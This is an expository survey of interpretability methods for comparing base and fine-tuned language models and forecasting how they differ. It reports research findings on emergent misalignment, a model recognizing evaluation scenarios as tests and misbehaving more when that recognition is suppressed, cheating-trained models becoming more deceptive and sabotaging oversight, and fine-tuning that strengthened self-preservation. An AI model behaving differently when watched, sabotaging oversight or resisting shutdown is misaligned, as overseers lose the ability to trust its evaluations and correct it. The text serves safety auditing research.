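Dumas and colleagues also tried transferring layers instead of activations. They replaced the Gemma base model's layers with the chat model's, a few more at a time, and asked each resulting model questions. With half the layers replaced, the model followed instructions but kept the base model's direct style.

The answer to "Who trained you?" changed later, when the replacement reached layers 20 to 25. The model then correctly identified itself as Gemma, trained by Google, whereas mixtures with fewer chat layers named ChatGPT and OpenAI. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the chat model's earlier layers represent that the speaker is a chatbot, and that the base model's later layers turn this into ChatGPT, the most likely chatbot given its training data.

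This is an informal result from one question and one pair of models. The mixtures with late chat layers seem to have included all the earlier chat layers too, so the experiment doesn't show that the late layers alone would be enough. Still, a crosscoder trained on layer 13 could miss the change in stated identity entirely. The transplant test at that layer would also miss it, because every condition, including the baseline, uses the chat model's later layers.

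### When both models hold the information

Two models can also behave differently even though the relevant information is decodable from both. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, while in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested language models on 48 sentences of these two types in English, Chinese and German. They compared the models' answers with what a linear probe could recover from the activations. For Qwen3-0.6B, the question-answering results were as follows:

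| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Promised" sentences, correct answers | 71% | 25% |
| "Promised" sentences, best probe | 93% | 90% |
| "Told" sentences, correct answers | 38% | 58% |
| "Told" sentences, best probe | 92% | 85% |

Instruction tuning barely changed what the probe could recover from the "promised" sentences, but accuracy on them fell by 46 percentage points. The "told" sentences help explain the drop. The base model chose the first person 71 percent of the time after "promised" and 63 percent after "told". For the tuned model, the figures were 25 and 42 percent. Neither model's answers depended strongly on the verb, and tuning mostly changed which person the model favored.

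Lu and colleagues then looked for the layer at which the information affects the answer. They copied activations from a source sentence into another sentence of the same language and type, at the positions of the two people and the second verb. To calculate their score, they took the share of wrong answers this corrected when the model had answered the source sentence correctly, and subtracted the share it corrected when the model had answered the source sentence wrongly.

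In the base model, the score peaked at 21 points in layers 18 to 20, and the probe worked best at layer 18. In the tuned model, the probe worked best at layer 16, but the score was slightly negative at layer 20 and peaked, at 37 points, only at layer 26. Steering the tuned model along the probe's direction flipped no answers at any strength. Instruction tuning thus seems to have moved the usable form of the information to later layers, while a decodable form remained in earlier layers. A crosscoder trained on a middle layer might classify this information as shared without showing that the models' answers differ.

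The evidence for this shift is thin. Lu and colleagues patched four models, but only the two small Qwen models are a base and tuned pair. In a 14-billion-parameter tuned model, the best patching layer also came ten layers after the best probing layer, but they did not patch its base version. The probes for the smaller models did much worse on "promised" sentences with verbs that were not in their training data, so the probes may have detected particular verbs instead of who leaves.

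The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's also depends on the question format. When the 14B model had to choose between two paraphrases of a "promised" sentence, it was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the probe. On forced-choice questions averaged over both orders of the options, the model was right 94 percent of the time.

A related study within single models shows that a null result can depend on how much of an activation researchers change. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about fictional worlds, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the right answer about 97 percent of the time, but the models gave it only about half the time. Shifting the activation along a single answer-related direction made almost no difference. On 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly, replacing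 the whole activation at layer 27 with one from a matching commonsense question corrected 57 percent. Because the model has only 28 layers, a replacement that late may simply have copied over the other question's answer.

### Shared features that the models use differently

Fine-tuning can improve behavior by strengthening a process that the base model already has. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, 2024) told Llama-7B what was in seven boxes, using statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and asked what one box contained. The base model was right 66 percent of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82 percent.

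Prakash and colleagues found that 72 attention heads were enough to reproduce the base model's full accuracy when the output of every other head was replaced with its average. These heads work out the position of the right object in the text, pass that position on, and fetch the object there. In the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, the same heads did the same jobs and reached 72 to 73 percent accuracy without the others. Prakash and colleagues had to add more heads to match the fine-tuned models' full accuracy, and these performed the same functions.

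They then copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. Copying from the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the fine-tuned level. This is partly expected, because those outputs carry the answer itself. Copying from the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy substantially, which is better evidence that an earlier step had improved. Both results show that Llama-7B's later layers can use the fine-tuned models' activations.

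A search for exclusive latents would probably miss such a change. If fine-tuning made a latent's contribution 25 percent larger, its relative decoder norm would be R = 1.25/2.25 ≈ 0.56, which would put the latent well inside the shared group.

Fine-tuning can also give an existing direction a new effect. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model interrupts itself with a word such as "Wait" and tries another approach. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model built from it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same reasoning texts. For each model, they averaged the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack and subtracted the overall average.

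The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, but neither made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction didn't directly make words like "wait" more likely, so its effect came from how the reasoning model's later layers respond to it. A crosscoder could correctly list this direction as shared, so a reviewer who looked only at exclusive latents would never examine it.

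Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models, and the direction they found is at most part of the mechanism behind backtracking. It was active in many contexts, sometimes without backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether reasoning models differ from their base models mainly in when they use existing abilities. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a vector to steer the base model. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text while the reasoning model runs alongside. When the two disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add.

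On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three hybrids based on Qwen2.5-32B gave these results:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitating another model's reasoning | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |

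Measured by accuracy rather than KL divergence, the hybrids recovered on average about 76 percent of the gap across three mathematics benchmarks for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 11 percent for the four trained by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities its base model already has, while imitation also changes those abilities. They acknowledge that the low figure for imitation could also mean their method failed to find good vectors.

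Control experiments on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs suggest that both the choice of vector and its timing matter. The full method recovered about 77 percent of the gap on two benchmarks. Choosing categories at random reduced this to between 20 and 28 percent, and using random directions made the hybrid perform worse than the base model. However, the hybrid needs the reasoning model at every token to determine when to steer, so the experiment shows that this timing is useful but not how the reasoning model produces it.

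The hybrid recovered essentially nothing for the pair that Ward and colleagues studied, which is also one of the imitation-trained pairs. The two findings are compatible because the base model has the direction that precedes backtracking but may lack the later computation that turns it into backtracking, which would explain why steering cannot produce the behavior.

A difference in when two models use the same concept is hard for a crosscoder to represent, because a shared latent cannot be active in one model and inactive in the other. The crosscoder must either miss the difference or split the concept into two latents, one exclusive to each model. After a split, a reviewer could mistake an old ability used at new times for a new ability.

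## Predicting how models will differ on new prompts

Transplant experiments show how much of a measured gap between two models is due to a set of latents. But a reviewer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how it will behave on prompts nobody has tried, which is harder to determine.

### What a fair test requires

In a fair test, the reviewer would predict behavioral differences using only the models' internals, and write the predictions down before seeing either model's answers. Each prediction would name a kind of prompt, a behavior, and the model that will show it more often. Someone else would then run both models on new prompts and score the predictions. Precision is the share of predictions that come true, and recall is the share of real differences that were predicted.

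Suppose two models differ in 20 ways that matter. A reviewer who reads their internals makes 50 predictions, and 10 come true, so precision is 20 percent and recall is 50 percent. A second reviewer, who has only read the models' answers to other prompts, makes 12 predictions, and 9 come true (75 percent precision, 45 percent recall). If the first reviewer's 10 correct predictions include all 9 of the second's, reading the internals has revealed one more difference but produced 38 more predictions to check. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on what that difference is.

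Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires a complete list of the real differences. Researchers have a nearly complete list only when they have implanted the differences themselves. Published studies meet some of these conditions but rarely all of them.

### A feature that tracks misalignment

The strongest positive evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples becomes malicious on unrelated subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one field at a time. The model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

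The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 open-ended prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. They then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Dupre la Tour and Mossing later found that ranking latents by attribution works better.

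The most effective latent was #10, which is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Its rise in activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Some of the aligned models had been fine-tuned on correct advice in the same fields, so the rise was not just an effect of fine-tuning. Adding the latent's direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. In both cases the researchers kept incoherent answers to at most 10 percent.

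The researchers selected the latent using the same 44 prompts that they used to score misalignment, so the perfect separation is not a held-out result. Two further experiments come closer to forecasting. In the first, they mixed good and bad training examples. With only 5 percent bad examples, latent #10 rose substantially, but the model still scored 0 percent for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25 percent bad examples for health advice and 75 percent for code. The latent therefore gave an early warning about the type of training data, but as a prediction about the 5 percent model's behavior, it would be a false alarm unless that model misbehaves on prompts outside the evaluation.

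The second experiment tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. It also scored 0 percent on the 44 prompts, but latent #10, which had been selected for a different kind of misbehavior, was more active than before. In other tests, models trained this way were more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

The latents were less useful for predicting what form the misbehavior would take. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and a latent for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. But this comparison used one training run per dataset. Steering with any single latent also failed to reproduce any model's overall pattern of misbehavior.

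OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the latents whose activation had fallen the most. The one that fell furthest is normally active at the start of the assistant's answers. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model, and under 1 percent of answers were incoherent. Many of the other latents that could realign the models had little effect when researchers subtracted them from the original model. A list of the features a model has gained would omit these protective features, even though losing them contributes to the misalignment.

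None of these latents is exclusive to the misaligned models. The SAE learned its dictionary from the base model, and the harmful fine-tuning changed how strongly the models used the same directions. So the clearest case of internal differences tracking behavior is a change in shared features.

### Why a known behavior makes the task easier

Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew about the misalignment, and had prompts that elicited it and a model that could grade it. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so they could expect the misaligned features to be among the largest changes.

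To see how much the method depended on this knowledge, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data instead of the evaluation prompts. Latent #10 and three latents for sarcasm were still among the 100 that rose most, so a reviewer who read the descriptions of all 100 might have noticed them. But the steering step still needed a behavior to measure, and the researchers don't know how well it would work without one.

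Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, also start from a known behavior. The researcher names a trait, such as flattery, and finds its direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken used this method to find Llama's directions for evil, flattery and hallucination, then compared them with Llama's decoder vectors in their crosscoder. The closest matches had cosine similarities of only 0.35, 0.38 and 0.26. The latent closest to flattery was described as relating to first-person pronouns and narcissistic personalities. A reviewer reading the latents one at a time would have had trouble finding any of these traits, even though a single direction can produce each of them.

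### What developers have found before release

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a pre-release audit of the model's internals, which Anthropic believes was the first for a frontier model. Anthropic trained an SAE on one snapshot of the model and used it to compare the model early in post-training with the finished version. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, the latents whose activation increased most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. This suggested that the model increasingly recognized the scenarios as tests.

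The company already had behavioral evidence for this, because statements by the model that it was being tested had become more common during training. The internal comparison added a reason to suspect that recognizing a test also affected answers in which the model didn't mention being tested.

Anthropic tested this by suppressing the latents, along with other directions related to testing, in 100 scenarios. Without suppression, the model said in over 80 percent of its answers that it was being tested, and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions made these statements much less common. Suppressing some of them also made the model misbehave, usually in 1 to 5 percent of scenarios and at most in 8 to 9 percent. Suppressing ten random latents of the same length had a smaller effect on the statements and caused no misbehavior. The evaluation results therefore seem to have depended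 partly on the model recognizing the tests, which matters for predicting how it will behave in real use.

The company then checked whether the latents' activations on a particular trial predicted the response. The activations predicted better than chance whether the model would mention being tested and whether it would misbehave, but they explained only a small part of the variation. Predictions based on the prompt alone were weaker than those that also used the response. So even latents that changed a lot during training and affected behavior when suppressed were poor predictors of individual responses.

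One possible reason is that a latent can differ greatly between two models but vary little between prompts. If its activation is about 1 on every test scenario in the early snapshot and about 3 on every scenario in the final model, it can be used to tell the models apart perfectly, but not to predict which scenarios will lead to misbehavior.

The comparison's results also depended on the prompts. On random chat questions, the latents that rose most mainly represented conversation formatting, and on ordinary documents the latents changed little. A reviewer who used only those texts would probably not have suspected that the model recognized tests.

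Anthropic also compared outputs directly, with a method that exaggerates the differences between two models' token scores:

amplified logit = new logit + α (new logit − old logit)

If a token scores 3 in the new model and 1 in the old one, its amplified score at α = 1 is 3 + (3 − 1) = 5. Amplifying the differences between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor made statements about being tested more frequent, and they often came earlier in the answer. It also revealed a tendency towards bluntness. The method requires access to the logits but no dictionary.

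Anthropic has continued to use interpretability in its reviews. In the alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.6, it experimented with SAE features and other interpretability methods as practical tools, according to the model's February 2026 system card.

### The yield of a search for exclusive latents

Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparisons of unrelated models are a better test of discovery because they didn't start from a particular behavior. From each model's exclusive latents, the researchers discarded those that were never active or whose descriptions predicted their activations poorly, and asked Claude to flag the rest for safety or ideological relevance. The numbers left at each stage were as follows:

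| | Qwen | Llama | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive latents | 6,553 | 6,553 | 6,533 | 6,533 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,455 | 5,376 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 | 276 | 185 |
| Main findings | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Across the four models, 1,063 of the 26,172 exclusive latents were flagged, leading to 8 main findings, or about one for every 130 flagged latents. This ratio doesn't measure precision, because the researchers presented only the clearest cases and other latents may also affect behavior. Not all eight findings correspond to a demonstrated difference in ordinary behavior. For example, steering with the latent for GPT-OSS's identity as ChatGPT reliably produced mentions of ChatGPT only at strengths that made the answers less coherent.

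The screening saves a lot of work. At five minutes per latent, reading all 13,106 exclusive latents for Qwen and Llama would take about 1,090 hours, compared with about 50 for the 602 that Claude flagged. But the screening is useful only if Claude flags the right latents, and counting the flagged latents doesn't test that.

Suppose that 1 percent of one model's 6,553 exclusive latents, or 66, correspond to real behavioral differences, and that the screen flags 90 percent of these and 3 percent of the others. It then flags 59 relevant latents and 195 irrelevant ones, so its precision is 23 percent. If only 0.1 percent are relevant, it flags 6 relevant latents and 196 irrelevant ones, and its precision falls to 3 percent. The totals, 254 and 202, are similar, so a reviewer can't tell from the number of flagged latents what share of them is relevant.

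The copyright latent in GPT-OSS-20B is the best example of a discovery, since the researchers hadn't known beforehand that the models differed in this way. The latent's description mentions AI responses that decline to reproduce copyrighted content, particularly song lyrics. Someone who had read only this description could have correctly predicted that GPT-OSS would refuse requests for lyrics more often than the DeepSeek model.

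Other descriptions would have led to wrong predictions. Llama has an exclusive latent for hate speech and Qwen has one for making explosives, yet the two models refused similarly on such safety topics. Predicting a difference in refusals from every such latent would have been wrong most of the time.

A latent's exclusivity also doesn't seem to indicate whether it matters for behavior. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen, its version of the party-alignment latent ranked 1,898th in exclusivity, as measured by relative decoder norm. A reviewer who read the 1,000 most exclusive latents would have missed the best-supported political difference.

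### Reading the traces of narrow fine-tuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) directly compares reading models' internals with reading their outputs. The study examined 33 models with known implanted changes. Twenty were trained on false facts, six on bad advice that made them broadly misaligned, six to hide a secret word, and one on sequences of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

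The researchers compared each fine-tuned model with its original version without using a dictionary. They ran both on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into related words, and also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", and with the averages added, the model answered a request for a joke with text about a cake-baking method.

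An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. A second agent could only chat with the models. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the general subject.

| Agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| With activation differences, no further questions | 82% | 24% |
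| With activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent with access to activation differences did much better even when it asked a tenth as many questions, or none. This is good evidence that a model's internals can reveal things that ordinary questioning misses. But the agents had to identify the purpose of the training, not predict answers to particular prompts, and the high success rate is for identifying the general subject. A reviewer who knows that a model's training was about cake baking can't tell from that which false instructions it will give.

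The researchers also warn that these models are unusually easy test cases. Each model's fine-tuning examples were all about one subject, so the model could reduce its training loss by representing that subject even on unrelated text. To check this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction with the original model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning text got worse in all three models they tested, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them, as expected if the models had overfitted.

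Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces. When half the data was unrelated text, no agent averaged above grade 2. The mixing also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, and this may explain part of the drop. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no detectable traces.

Implanted behaviors let researchers measure recall, but the training that creates them can make them easier to find. Success on models with these behaviors may therefore overstate how well a method would work on a normal release. This concern applies to the ten models on which *Delta-Crosscoder* succeeded.

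### Comparing methods that read only outputs

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, scored predicted differences on new prompts, as a fair test requires. They collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts and generated hypotheses such as "model A uses more tables". They then tested the hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts. For each prompt, a language model judged whether the behavior applied more to one of the answers and, if so, whether the hypothesis had named the right model. This gave two scores:

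frequency = prompts where the behavior applies / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the hypothesis names the right model / prompts where the behavior applies

The two scores, accuracy and frequency, distinguish rare but reliable differences from common but weak ones. A behavior that applies to 10 percent of prompts, always in the predicted direction, produces a net difference of 10 percentage points across all prompts. So does one that applies to every prompt but goes in the predicted direction only 55 percent of the time. In one comparison, the hypothesis that a fine-tuned Qwen model gave harmful advice was 100 percent accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4 percent (17 of 500 prompts).

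Kempf and colleagues compared two ways of generating hypotheses about how two models differ. In one, a language model read both models' answers to each prompt, listed the differences, and summarized those that recurred. In the other, a separate "reader" model processed both answers, and an SAE on the reader identified latents that were active more often on one model's answers. These latents reflect how the reader represents the text, not the internals of the models being compared, so the result doesn't show whether those internals would have helped.

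The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. The language model's hypotheses were more abstract. For example, one was "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method pointed to pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language model identified that the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. A latent that responds to local patterns in a text might easily miss a property of the whole answer, such as its length.

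Both methods also found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A manual check confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent. Reading outputs can therefore also reveal previously unknown differences between models.

Both methods detected real side effects of training in a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user was female, such as shorter answers, but neither detected the assumption itself. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts, and that few of the prompts gave it a reason to. They think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. Reading internals should have an advantage in a case like this, but their study didn't test that.

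### Forecasting the side effects of training

Some forecasts of changes in behavior are fairly good even without access to a model's internals. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to increase one trait at a time and measured the effect on 23 other traits. Some side effects were worrying. Training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to help with harmful requests, and training it to claim sentience strengthened its drive for self-preservation.

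They tried to predict these side effects in several ways and compared the predictions with the measured changes by rank correlation:

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Asking the same model for the trait in its system prompt | 0.58 |
| The model's average change when trained on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
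| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts of its own changes | 0.24 |

The third row is an average that doesn't depend on which trait the researchers trained. It still predicts behavioral changes fairly well, because a model tends to change in similar ways whatever it is trained on. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, tended to move back towards its base model, showing less care for the user and refusing fewer harmful requests. A method could predict these two changes correctly from the model's internals without picking up anything specific to that fine-tuning. To show that a feature predicts the effects of a particular fine-tuning, the method would need to do better than this average.

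Hunter and colleagues also looked at activations in an earlier version of the experiment, which used Qwen3-8B-Base. They first identified six factors, which are groups of traits that tend to change together. Shifts in the model's activations recovered only one of the six better than chance. The experiment used a single base model and only one training run for each trait and method, so a better way of reading the activations might still work well.
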